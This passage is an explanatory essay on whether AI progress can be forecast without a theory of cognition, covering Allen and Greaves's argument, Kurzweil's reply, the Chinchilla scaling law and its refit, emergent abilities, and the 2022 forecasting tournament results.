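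Accurate predictions can still help researchers find explanations. Binz and colleagues studied a task in which people choose between two products using experts' ratings, focusing on choices that Centaur had predicted but a simple, readable model had missed. These choices suggested that people mix two rules of thumb, counting the good ratings and trusting the best expert, instead of using them in a fixed order. A version of the simple model that mixed the two rules predicted the choices about as well as Centaur, and a person could still read and check its rules.

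## Does a missing theory of mind make AI unpredictable?

Centaur can predict people's choices even though scientists have no accepted theory of how people choose. A machine that matched human thought would have to make good choices itself, in far more varied situations. Some critics argue that nobody can build such a machine until scientists understand how thinking works. The best-known version of this argument is *The Singularity Isn't Near*, an October 2011 article by Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and computer scientist Mark Greaves. It responded to Ray Kurzweil, who expected the Singularity in about 2045.

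In its strongest form, the argument has five steps.

1. Human-level AI needs the right software as well as fast computers, because a faster computer only runs today's software sooner.
2. Nobody can write that software without a deep scientific understanding of cognition.
3. That understanding depends on discoveries that nobody has made yet.
4. Nobody can schedule discoveries.
5. Therefore nobody can forecast the date of human-level AI.

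Allen and Greaves supported the second step with a comparison that Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* repeats. Someone with a complete diagram of a bird's anatomy still couldn't simulate its flight without knowing how the parts work together. They supported the fourth step with the history of research on the brain, nuclear fusion and cancer. *Existential risk from AI* quotes their conclusion that major conceptual breakthroughs "don't arrive when predicted", which is close to Popper's point about future knowledge.

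Allen and Greaves also thought that discoveries about the brain would get harder to make, which they called the complexity brake. As researchers learn more about a natural system, they need more specialised knowledge to describe it and more complicated theories to explain it. The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011) quotes the pair's observation that the closer scientists look at the brain, the more variation they find among its neurons.

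Loeb (2015), in *Why we needn't fear the "singularity"*, compared progress in AI to progress in space travel. Engineers advanced from propeller planes to rockets while astronomers discovered billions of galaxies, so the edge of the known universe receded faster than anyone could travel. He thought neuroscientists were making the goal of AI more distant in the same way, by showing that a single neuron does far more than a transistor. But just as discovering distant galaxies didn't make the Moon harder to reach, discovering new complications in neurons delays a machine that copies the brain but may not delay one that does the same work by other means. Loeb partly accepted this, since he expected networks of simple, 1950s-style artificial neurons to make whole professions obsolete even if nobody improved on them.

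Allen and Greaves drew a stronger conclusion than the five steps support. They wrote that the Singularity would be a very long time coming, but breakthroughs that can't be scheduled may also come early. Only the complexity brake favours a late date, and AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* (2015) points out that the pair gave no measure of how fast research was moving or how far it had to go. Without both measures, slow progress over a long distance doesn't rule out arrival by 2045.

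Sceptics have contrasted AI with a crewed flight to Mars. People have already flown to the Moon and landed machines on Mars, and engineers know the physics of the journey, so they can list what is missing and estimate what it would take. Nobody understands intelligence well enough to plan AI that way. The contrast is fair, but knowing the physics wasn't enough to predict when people would go to Mars. In August 1969 the rocket engineer Wernher von Braun proposed sending the first crew in November 1981, and as of 2026 nobody had gone.

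### Kurzweil's reply

Kurzweil based his date on what he called the law of accelerating returns, which states that information technology improves exponentially. Allen and Greaves objected that this was not a physical law and could stop working. Kurzweil's answer, which *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* (2011) quotes at length, was that predictable totals can come from unpredictable parts. Physicists can predict the pressure of a gas very precisely even though nobody can predict the path of one molecule. He thought research projects average out in the same way. When one technology reaches its limit, as vacuum tubes did, researchers work harder on the next one.

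The more discoveries AI needs, the better the averaging works. Suppose discoveries arrive at random, at an average rate of λ a year, and AI needs k of them. The average wait is k/λ years, with a standard deviation of √k/λ. If AI needs 300 small improvements and engineers make ten a year, the average wait is 30 years and the standard deviation is 1.7. If it needs three large breakthroughs and scientists make one a decade, the average wait is still 30 years, but the standard deviation is 17. A gas contains so many molecules that the uncertainty almost vanishes. Kurzweil's prediction depended on AI resembling the first case, while Allen and Greaves thought it resembled the second, but neither side knew how many discoveries AI needed.

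Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, distinguish two kinds of progress, grind and insight. Project managers are fairly good at forecasting grind, such as the work needed to finish a video game. Many forecasters have expected human-level AI once computers match some property of the brain, such as its number of operations per second. Armstrong and Sotala point out that this treats AI as pure grind, often without showing that no insight is needed.

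Kurzweil also argued that the brain must be simpler than it looks. He estimated that the human genome holds only tens of millions of bytes of design information, far too little to specify the brain's 100 trillion connections one by one, so most of the brain must consist of repeated patterns. The genome's size limits how long the design can be, but a short design can still be hard to understand. Neuroscientists still can't derive a theory of thought from the genome, even though geneticists have read all of it.

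He made a better point in passing, that much of AI had advanced without significant insight into the brain, and that an AI system, like a child, could learn from experience what its designers had not built into it.

### Early forecasts of thinking machines

In 1950, Alan Turing made one of the first dated predictions about AI. He proposed a game in which a questioner exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Turing believed that in about fifty years, a computer with about a billion bits of memory would play so well that an average questioner would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying it after five minutes.

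Turing expected the programming to be the hard part, and he estimated the labour from his own speed. He could write about a thousand digits of program a day, so sixty people working at that rate for fifty years would produce about 1.1 billion digits (60 × 50 × 365 × 1,000). By 2000 an ordinary home computer had roughly the memory he had specified, but nobody had a program that could play the imitation game as well as he had forecast. In 2024 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported that questioners took OpenAI's GPT-4 for a human in 54% of five-minute conversations, well above the 30% that Turing's forecast required. Nobody had written GPT-4's abilities line by line. Turing himself had suggested a quicker method than that, building a machine like a child's mind and teaching it.

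The Oxford philosopher John Lucas argued in 1961 that no machine could ever equal a human mind. He relied on Kurt Gödel's theorem that, for any consistent set of formal rules that covers arithmetic, there is a true statement the rules can't prove, equivalent to "these rules cannot prove this statement". Lucas thought that a person could see that the statement is true and a machine following the rules could not. Armstrong and Sotala reply that nobody has written down the corresponding statement for a human being, so nobody knows whether people could see that it is true. They add that Lucas assumed a real computer program behaves like a perfect system of logic, when it may be more like a person, who copes with holding some inconsistent beliefs. Lucas set no date, so nobody can score his prediction as they can Turing's.

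Armstrong and Sotala studied a larger collection of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, which two researchers at the Singularity Institute (later MIRI) had found in the literature. Of these, 95 implied a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year. He took the midpoint if the source gave a range, the year with a 50% chance if it gave probabilities, and the median if it reported a group of experts. If a source predicted a machine somewhat weaker or stronger than human level, he used its date unchanged.

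The experts' dates often differed by fifty years. Of 62 expert predictions, 21 (34%) put human-level AI 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of 33 non-expert predictions (39%). The 15 predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern, though a sample that small could reveal only a large difference. Only 12 of the 55 predictors whose life expectancy Armstrong and Sotala could estimate gave a date within five years of their expected death, so the data didn't support the popular joke that experts expect AI just in time to save them from death.

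The comparison between experts and non-experts was faulty. In 2016 Katja Grace of AI Impacts reported that the spreadsheet column behind it recorded the justification for each prediction, not who made it. A prediction counted as "expert" if it relied on expert authority, so an expert who argued from a model could be classed as a non-expert. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that this was a mistake. Their study therefore doesn't show whether experts predict AI better than other people.

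Armstrong and Sotala's reasons for expecting poor accuracy don't depend on that comparison. Their main reason is that AI forecasters get almost no feedback, and Kahneman and Klein thought an expert's intuition needs feedback. The only clearly favourable feature they found was that people expect such forecasts to contain errors. They also noted that forecasters can improve their chances by splitting the problem up and making checkable interim predictions.

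### Steam engines and aeroplanes

The argument fails if people can build a thinking machine before they understand thinking. Cannon (2011) objected in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand* that they could, because scanning lets people model systems they don't understand. Allen and Greaves's answer on scanning was that a model made from a scan must still include how each part behaves. Biologists published the wiring diagram of the worm *C. elegans* in 1986, but it didn't show how strong each connection was, and they could not reproduce the worm's behaviour from it.

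Inventors have had more success by building something different and improving it by trial. Thomas Newcomen, an English ironmonger, installed his first successful steam engine at a coal mine in 1712. It turned less than 1% of the heat from its coal into useful work. Around 1770 the engineer John Smeaton nearly doubled the efficiency of such engines by building a small one and changing one part at a time. James Watt's separate condenser, patented in 1769, saved still more coal.

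None of them had a theory of how heat becomes work. In 1824 the French engineer Sadi Carnot showed that the most work any engine can get from heat depends only on the temperatures between which it operates. By the 1850s physicists could write the largest possible efficiency as

η = 1 − T_c/T_h,

where T_h and T_c are the temperatures of the hot and cold parts, measured from absolute zero. With steam at 100 °C (373 K) and a condenser at 30 °C (303 K), no engine can exceed 19%. Engineers had been building steam engines for more than a century before anyone could tell them this. They did have some science to work with, however. It was air pressure that pushed Newcomen's piston down, and physicists had been measuring that since the 1640s.

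Wilbur and Orville Wright had a formula for the lift on a wing, but some of its numbers were wrong. The formula was

L = kV²SC,

where V is the speed of the air, S is the area of the wing, C depends on the wing's shape and angle, and k is a constant for air. Their glider of 1901 produced only about a third of the lift they had calculated. That autumn they built a wind tunnel and tested about 200 small wings in it. They also concluded that the accepted value of k, 0.005, was about 50% too high. With their own measurements they designed a much better glider in 1902, and on 17 December 1903 they flew an aeroplane with an engine. Ludwig Prandtl published a theory from which engineers could calculate the lift of a real wing only in 1918.

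The Wright brothers did not need to know how a bird's parts work together, because they weren't simulating a bird. But they couldn't predict their own success. Wilbur later recalled telling Orville in 1901 that people would not fly for fifty years.

Practice got ahead of theory in these two cases, but it doesn't always. Trial and error succeeds when a poor version does part of the job and the builder can measure whether the next one does more of it. Newcomen's engine pumped water at under 1% efficiency, and a glider with a third of the expected lift still glides. But Szilard could not have improved beryllium step by step into a source of nuclear power. Alchemists tried for centuries to turn lead into gold, and heating and mixing could not have worked, because chemical reactions leave the nucleus unchanged.

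### Large neural networks

Training a neural network gives its builders this kind of gradual feedback. A large language model is a network with billions of adjustable numbers. Given a piece of text, it assigns a probability to each possible next word, and a training program then changes all the numbers slightly to make the actual next word more probable. Further training rewards answers that prove correct. Researchers chose the network's layout largely by trying alternatives and keeping those that reduced the errors, and they got much of the later improvement from more data and bigger computers. They didn't need a theory of what a belief is, or any of the 70 definitions of intelligence that Legg and Hutter collected.

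Language models did need some new ideas. Most of them use a design called the transformer, which researchers at Google published in 2017 for translating languages. No one had planned when it would be invented. So the argument is right that AI depended on discoveries, but they were about which designs train well, not how people think.

In 2011 Allen and Greaves pointed out that the best medical programs held a huge amount of knowledge about the body but could not work out that a tightrope walker must have good balance. Language models have been able to make such inferences for years. The hardest case for the second step is the recent proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Armstrong and Sotala had used it as an example of a problem that only insight could solve. On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof he had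 found with Anthropic's model Claude. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the next day that the proof, 17 million lines in the proof-checking language Lean, is correct.

Alpöge contributed a good deal. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a letter in which he explains that he had the idea of combining two approaches and chose the setting in which to try it. After that, he writes, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". A machine that needs such a partner may not match a human mathematician in every respect, and it doesn't meet the Forecasting Research Institute's definition of AGI. But Claude did work that people had thought required deep insight, and its makers had no theory of insight. The second step is therefore false for at least one very demanding kind of thought.

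### No date, no ceiling and no explanation

Engineers can evidently succeed without a theory, but they then lack several things that a theory would have given them.

The timing of AI advances is hard to predict. According to Mowshowitz, forecasts on the site Metaculus put a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in the 2040s as recently as July, and around 2035 just before Alpöge's announcement. He adds that many forecasters don't update often, so their real expectations were probably somewhat earlier, though nowhere near 2026. Within a week of the announcement, traders on a prediction market raised the chance that someone would settle another famous problem, P versus NP, before 2028 from 5% to over 50%. P versus NP asks whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check. Mowshowitz thought the traders had overreacted, but neither he nor they had a way to calculate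 the right probability.

Even a measure of partial progress can mislead. The Riemann hypothesis says that certain points, the nontrivial zeros of a function, all lie on one line. Mathematicians had long known that every zero was less than 1/2 away from it. Aaronson (2026) recalls in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that AI had lowered this limit to 3/8 before Alpöge's proof. That was only a quarter of the distance, and the proof covered the rest at once. In 2009, Aaronson had thought a few thousand years was a reasonable guess for when superhuman AI would arrive. At dinner the night before the news of the proof, someone asked whether an AI proof was still several years away, and he replied that nobody should be sure of such things anymore.

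They also have no equivalent of Carnot's formula. An engineer in 1860 who measured an engine's efficiency at 10% could use the formula to calculate how much better the engine might get. Nobody can calculate how capable a neural network could become with a given amount of computing, or whether the present method will fall short of AGI. The nearest substitutes are scaling laws, which researchers have fitted to past training runs. These laws predict a model's error but not what the model will be able to do.

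Finally, they often can't explain the success. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 372 mathematical results. The next day, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The Mathocalypse* that almost nobody had yet understood any of the proofs. His wife, the computer scientist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked for years on one of the conjectures, and described the paper that proved it as almost impossible to read without help from AI. *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, by De Toffoli and Duede, argues that a proof should give people understanding, and that these proofs have failed to do so. This objection concerns the proofs' value to mathematicians and doesn't bear on whether they are correct. Mathematicians may come to understand them with time, as physicists came to understand the steam engine. But understanding a proof would not explain how Claude found it, and without that explanation a forecaster can't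 tell which problems the next model will solve.

### Whether a conceptual advance is still missing

The psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus accepts the Riemann result but denies that it brings AGI much closer. Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, stresses that Alpöge guided the work for months, that Lean can check every step, and that people had already written a library of more than two million lines of mathematics for Lean. Medicine and business have nothing similar to Lean and its library. He compares the proof to the 1997 chess victory of IBM's Deep Blue, which led to little outside chess. The comparison is weak in one respect, because Deep Blue could only play chess, while people also use Claude to write software.

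Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, draws the opposite conclusion from almost the same premise. He thinks the methods behind the proof should make AI very good at anything people can definitely test, including making better AI. Both men expect the most progress where a computer can check the answer, but they disagree about how much of the world's important work is like that. Researchers can investigate that question one field at a time without a theory of mind.

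Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, thinks AI lacks an understanding of the physical world. He left Meta to work on this problem at his own company, AMI Labs. Dina (2026) reports in *A toddler beats ChatGPT* that he considers large language models a dead end. In Seoul in October 2026, he granted that they do very well at programming and mathematics, where the sequences are predictable. But according to ITHome's *"AI godfather" Yann LeCun* (2026), he pointed out that a teenager learns to drive with a few hours' practice, while no company has a car that can drive itself everywhere. He wants to build "world models" that would learn physical regularities and predict the results of actions.

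LeCun supports this with a calculation described in *Yann LeCun* (Yang, 2026). A large language model trains on 20 to 30 trillion tokens, each roughly a word. At about three bytes per token, that is 60 to 90 terabytes. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerves carry about 2 megabytes a second, so the child has taken in about 115 terabytes through the eyes. That is at least as much data as the model gets from nearly all the public text on the internet. LeCun concludes that training on text alone will never produce human-level AI.

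The arithmetic is right, but it isn't enough to support the conclusion. Most of what the eye sends is repetitive, since a room looks much the same from second to second, so a count of bytes overstates how much a child could learn from it. Children who are born blind miss all 115 terabytes and still learn to reason. Developers also train many current models on images and sound, so a claim about text alone doesn't apply to those models. The lack of a fully self-driving car is stronger evidence, because most adults can drive.

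LeCun's position is also much narrower than Allen and Greaves's, because he doesn't think engineers must wait for neuroscientists to explain cognition. He proposes to train a different kind of network on different data and see whether it works. His rivals built language models by the same trial and error.

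## Scaling laws: measured regularities in AI training

Training a large language model can occupy thousands of processors for months, which makes trial and error expensive. Developers therefore experiment on small models and extrapolate to large ones using scaling laws, which are fitted formulas that relate a model's error to its size, the amount of training data or the computation used to train it.

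### Loss and the Chinchilla formula

Developers measure this error as the loss. They give the model some text and record the probability p it assigns to each actual next token. The loss for one token is −ln p, and the model's loss is the average over the tokens. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 50% would have a loss of 0.69, and one that always gave 32,000 possible tokens equal probability would have a loss of 10.4. No model can reach zero on ordinary text, because the writer could often have chosen a different word.

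Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, describe how they trained more than 400 models at DeepMind. The models had from 70 million to 16 billion adjustable numbers, or parameters, and learned from 5 to 500 billion tokens. The researchers fitted the final losses with the formula

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have. A/N^α is the extra loss that comes from the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the extra loss that comes from its limited training. The best fit had E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

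The team then built a larger model, Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens. For these numbers N^0.34 is about 4,870 and D^0.28 is about 2,520, so

L = 1.69 + 406.4/4,870 + 410.7/2,520 = 1.69 + 0.08 + 0.16,

or about 1.94 before rounding the terms. This corresponds to a typical probability of 14% for the correct token. Further improvement is expensive. Halving the 0.08 would take nearly 8 times as many parameters, and halving the 0.16 would take about 12 times as much data.

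The formula also shows how to divide a fixed computing budget between parameters and training tokens, since a training run takes roughly 6ND computations. For DeepMind's earlier model Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters but only 300 billion training tokens, the formula gives a loss of 1.99, slightly worse than Chinchilla's for a similar amount of computation. Hoffmann and colleagues predicted that a model a quarter of Gopher's size, trained on over four times the data, would perform better. Chinchilla did, even though it was more than four times as large as any model used for the fit.

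Their constants were partly wrong. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered the losses of 240 of the models from the colours of the dots in a published chart and refitted the formula. They got E = 1.82, α = 0.35 and β = 0.37, which gives Chinchilla a loss of 1.97 instead of 1.94. The DeepMind researchers confirmed that their fitting program had stopped too early.

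The difference of 0.03 is small, but the two sets of constants imply different optimal numbers of training tokens per parameter. For a model with Chinchilla's budget, the original constants give about 70, while the new ones give about 20, which is what Chinchilla had. The derivation in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) shows that the optimal number scales with computation C as C^((α − β)/(α + β)). With the original exponents it would nearly double for every thousandfold increase in computation, while with the new ones it would fall slightly.

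Two formulas can therefore agree closely on existing models and disagree about much larger ones. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports a hindcast on DeepMind's data, in which researchers fitted a formula to the lower-compute runs and forecast the higher-compute ones, up to 50 times beyond the fit. The forecasts got worse the further they went beyond the fitted runs.

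### OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's loss

OpenAI forecast across a much bigger gap in computation. According to its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), researchers fitted the formula

L(C) = aC^b + c

to smaller models trained with up to 10,000 times less computation than GPT-4. Here C is the computation, b is negative, and c is the part of the loss that more computation can't remove. They made the forecast shortly after GPT-4's training began, without using any of its early results, and measured the loss on OpenAI's own program code, which they had kept out of the training data. The final loss was very close to the forecast.

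OpenAI's engineers, like Voyager's navigators, helped their forecast come true. They did so by developing training methods that behave the same way at every scale. A team that changes its methods between small and large models can't expect the same accuracy, and one success isn't enough to tell how often such forecasts fail.

The forecast gave the loss that GPT-4 would have if OpenAI finished the training run as planned. Unlike Moore's law, a scaling law doesn't include time as a variable. To predict when a model will reach a given loss, a forecaster also has to predict how much computation someone will pay for, and when.

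### Emergent abilities and the choice of score

We can't tell from a forecast of loss how well a language model will answer questions or write programs, which is what people use it for. Chinchilla scored 67.5% on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams in 57 subjects, more than 7 percentage points above Gopher. Nobody could have calculated that gain from the formula. Chinchilla did worse than Gopher in four subjects, including college mathematics, where it scored 32% to Gopher's 37%. That exam has only about a hundred questions, so the drop may be due to chance.

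In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues described abilities that small models lack and larger ones have, which they called emergent. On some tasks, every model below a certain size did about as well as random guessing, while larger models did far better. The improvement could not have been predicted by extending a trend in the small models' results, because they showed none.

Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that some of these jumps come from the way researchers score the answers. Suppose a task has 20 steps and a single mistake makes the answer wrong. If a model gets each step right with probability p, its chance of a correct answer is p²⁰. Suppose also that every tenfold increase in computation adds 8 percentage points to p.

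| Computation | Each step correct | Whole answer correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 0.03% |
| 10 | 75% | 0.3% |
| 100 | 83% | 2.4% |
| 1,000 | 91% | 15% |
| 10,000 | 99% | 82% |

On a test of a hundred such problems, the two smallest models would probably get none right and the largest would get about 82 right. The ability seems to appear suddenly, although p rose by the same amount each time. A researcher who scored each step separately would have seen steady progress.

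This helps a forecaster only if she can predict p very accurately. If she expected p to be 97% instead of 99% for the largest model, her forecast for the share of answers it gets right would fall from 82% to 54%. The all-or-nothing score may also be the one that matters, since a program with one serious mistake may not run. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) also cites later research in which some sudden improvements remained under a different score.

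### How often task scores follow a simple curve

Lourie and colleagues also examined how common irregular results are. They reanalyzed 46 tasks on which Samir Gadre and colleagues had tested language models in 2024, including reading comprehension and common-sense questions. For each task they checked whether the scores lay close to a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss, because a forecaster can extend a straight line.

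Only 18 of the 46 tasks, or 39%, improved in this smooth way. The other 28 were each irregular in one of five ways. On some tasks, models with a lower loss did worse, which researchers call inverse scaling. On others, the scores changed direction, scattered too widely to extrapolate, or showed no trend. The remaining tasks had a breakthrough, where scores stayed low and then rose steeply.

Even when models get consistently worse at a task as they get larger, that trend is not a safe basis for a forecast. In a task called hindsight neglect, a model has to judge whether a bet was sensible when someone made it, regardless of how it turned out. Larger models had done worse at this until GPT-4, which got nearly every question right.

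The 39% depends on how researchers run the tests. Lourie and colleagues compared results on ten of the tasks with a second group's results and found clearly different trends in three. Scores on CommonsenseQA, a set of common-sense questions, changed direction in Gadre's data but followed a clean curve in the second group's. Gadre's team had offered fewer answer choices, among other differences. BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed no trend in the second group's data because the models' losses were too similar to reveal one. Some of the 28 irregular tasks might also follow a curve if researchers tested a wider range of models.

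### Forecasts of task scores in 2026

Several groups have since tried other ways to forecast task scores. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, collected the scores of about 7,000 models on six tests. They estimated a "capability boundary" rather than a typical score. The boundary is the score that 98% of models with a given amount of training computation do not exceed. For models trained with 10²⁴ operations, for example, it is 54% on a set of hard competition mathematics problems.

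Zhang and colleagues fitted the boundary to models from one period and checked it on models from the next three months. In four of the six tests, the share of new models below the boundary was within 2 percentage points of the intended 98%. But at 96%, twice as many models beat the boundary as forecast (4% instead of 2%). The average error across all six tests was 2.2 points, compared with 3.6 for a boundary that ignored computation. They compared only models within the range of computation they had already covered, so the results are little evidence about larger models.

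In mathematics, the boundary kept rising even for the same amount of computation. Models trained only to predict text score far below it, so a good score depends heavily on further training, which the Chinchilla formula doesn't cover. Improvements in this further training probably raised the boundary.

In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) look for signs of progress before a model can solve a problem. They show the model a solution written by an expert (a person or a stronger model) and record its predictions for each token. A weak model may fail to produce the solution but still rank the expert's next token among its top five predictions. They compute 80 measures from these predictions and choose the one that has been easiest to extrapolate.

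They tested this on one model, OLMo-3-7B. Using results from its first 80,000 training steps, they forecast its scores on ten tasks after 1.4 million steps, about 18 times as far into training. Their average error was 2.4 percentage points, compared with 5.9 for forecasts from the loss and 5.5 for forecasts from computation. But their method was the most accurate on only five of the ten tasks. On one set of easy science questions, its error was 4.9 points, compared with 0.1 for the forecast from the loss.

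Instead of choosing a formula, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, trained a small neural network on the records of 144 training runs and 66 tasks to learn the shapes of the curves. Given the first fifth of a new run, the network forecasts the remaining scores with an average error of 1.99 points. An S-shaped formula had an error of 3.56, even though it was given the true future loss. The network's uncertainty estimates are also well calibrated, with 77.6% of the scores falling inside ranges that should have contained 80%.

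This is another case of prediction without a theory, like Centaur's predictions of people's choices. It can be very useful to a developer deciding whether to continue a run. But a forecaster asking in early 2026 whether an AI model would soon help prove the Riemann hypothesis could not have used either method, because she would have had no earlier scores to give Hu's network and no expert's proof to show the model, as Patel's method requires.

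### Kepler's laws and scaling laws

Scaling laws describe how a model's loss falls as a power of its size, data and computation. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) compares them to Kepler's laws, as simple regularities that researchers found by measurement. Kepler published his third law in 1619, and astronomers used it for decades before Newton derived it from gravity in 1687. Simon, Kunin and colleagues expect a theory to follow for scaling laws too, but they write that "we still do not know" why loss follows a power law.

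Kepler's third law is a good comparison for scaling laws, but it was much more exact. Its powers, 2 for the period and 3 for the distance, are the same for every planet. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the scaling exponent for data at 0.28, while Besiroglu and colleagues got 0.37 from many of the same training runs.

Newton's theory also explained when Kepler's law would fail. The law is exact only for a very light planet pulled by nothing except the Sun, and astronomers could calculate how much Jupiter's gravity would disturb the other planets' orbits. Nobody has a theory that allows a similar calculation for scaling laws, so a developer planning a training run with 1,000 times more computation than any before it can't calculate whether the curve will continue that far.

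### Explanations of the power law

The most popular explanation is that the power law comes from the text. By Zipf's law, the second most common word in a language appears about half as often as the most common, the third about a third as often, and so on. Facts and skills may follow a similar pattern. Suppose the skill with rank k comes up with a frequency proportional to k^−(1+a), and a model with N parameters has room for the N most common skills. The loss that remains comes from all the rarer ones. Adding up their frequencies gives a total roughly proportional to

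N^−a,

which is a power law whose exponent depends on the text. Each new skill costs as much to store as the last but comes up less often.

*From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* (2025) derives scaling laws from word frequencies more carefully. The derivation uses one law for how fast new words appear as a text grows, and another for how the text's total information grows. Each step needs its own assumptions, and the paper leaves open why language follows the second law.

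Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, went further and calculated an exponent from measurements of text. They start from the fact that words far apart in a text have only a weak statistical connection. The strength of the connection falls with the distance n between them as n^−β, where this β is not the one in the Chinchilla formula. With P tokens of training data, random noise hides any connection weaker than about 1/√P. A model can therefore make use of words up to a distance of about

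n* = P^(1/(2β)).

If β were 1, four times as much data would let the model use context twice as long. Longer context makes the next word easier to predict, and the remaining avoidable uncertainty falls as n^−γ. Substituting n* for n gives an excess loss that falls as P^(−γ/(2β)).

The researchers measured γ and β, then trained models on different amounts of text. The loss fell at about the predicted rate, and the prediction had no adjustable constants to improve the match. But they used only two fairly small collections, one of short children's stories and one of Wikipedia articles, and considered only models limited mainly by a lack of data.

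*On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) describes experiments with much simpler data, including random walks on a network of points, where a model has to predict which point comes next. According to Cagnetta and colleagues, the loss followed a power law even when the data had no obvious one.

Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, argue that the exponents come from the way language models work. In their account, three features of the models matter:

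- The model turns its raw scores into probabilities with a function called softmax. As its predictions become more confident, each training step improves them less, and this part of the loss falls as the cube root of training time.
- The model stores more features than it has separate dimensions to hold them, so they interfere with one another. The resulting error is inversely proportional to the network's width m.
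- Many layers make similar small corrections, and their mistakes partly average out. This error is inversely proportional to the number of layers, ℓ.

A network of width m with ℓ layers has about 12m²ℓ parameters. If engineers enlarge it without changing its proportions, the number of parameters, N, grows as the cube of the width, so an error proportional to 1/m is also proportional to 1/N^(1/3). The exponent for data is also 1/3, because a model that reads each text once can train for longer only if it has more data. When developers increase size and data together, the avoidable loss falls with computation, C, as C^(−1/6), so halving it takes 64 times as much computation.

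If this is right, scaling laws are more like Kepler's laws than they seem. Jupiter's moons obey his third law with the same exponents as the planets but a different constant, because Jupiter's mass is different from the Sun's. Liu and Gore likewise expect better data or a better design to change A and B but leave the exponents at about a third. They present this as a hypothesis that still needs testing, and they say the evidence on width and depth is weaker than the evidence on training time.

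Researchers in 2026 agree that loss follows a power law over a wide range, but disagree about what sets the exponent. In April Simon and colleagues wrote that the exponents don't appear to be simple fractions, and that most people in the field think they depend largely on the data. Two months later Liu and Gore argued that the exponent is exactly one third. They suggest that Cagnetta's theory may apply early in training, when the model's predictions for most words are still uncertain, and that their own may apply later.

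The published fits can't settle whether the exponents are a third or depend on the data and happen to be close to a third. Besiroglu's exponents of 0.35 and 0.37 each have a standard error of 0.02, so they are compatible with both possibilities. Changing the data is a better test. Hoffmann and colleagues repeated part of their study on web pages and on program code, and found that the best balance between model size and amount of data hardly changed. But that balance depends only on β/(α + β), so it would stay the same even if new data doubled both exponents.

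## When: how forecasts of AI progress have scored

A scaling law contains no dates, so predicting when AI will reach a given level of ability requires judgement or trends in test results over time. Readers of *The Year 2000* had to wait 33 years to grade it, but forecasts about AI have been scored much sooner because, since 2022, several organisations have asked people for probabilities on precise questions with deadlines a few years away.

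### The 2022 tournament

In 2022, 169 people took part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which covered AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. They included experts in these subjects and superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate short-range forecasts in scored tournaments. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the results for the first 38 of the 172 questions.

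Participants predicted when an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. The superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance, and the experts 8.6%.

Both groups also underestimated AI on three benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks used to score AI systems. Superforecasters gave AI a 9.3% chance of the result it achieved on MATH (competition problems), 7.2% on MMLU (exam questions) and 20.1% on QuALITY (questions about long texts). Experts gave it 21.4%, 25% and 43.5%. These results and the Olympiad gold are closer to one surprise than to four, because all four reflect language models improving faster than people expected. Multiplying the four probabilities as if the results were independent gives about 1 in 32,000 for superforecasters and 1 in 500 for experts, which overstates how surprising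 the results were.

The forecasters underestimated progress in AI but overestimated it in green technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured about 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. The experts expected more progress than the superforecasters in both fields, which made them more accurate on AI and less accurate on green technology. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

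Individual forecasters in both groups easily beat a sample of the educated public, but they did not beat the simple rules of predicting no change or extending the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute explains that many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly, and simple rules do well on both. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but it did no better than extending the trend.

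The Institute had also hoped to learn whose beliefs about the distant future deserve trust, but it found no correlation between people's accuracy on these questions and their estimates of long-term risks, including the risk from AI.

### The survey for 2025

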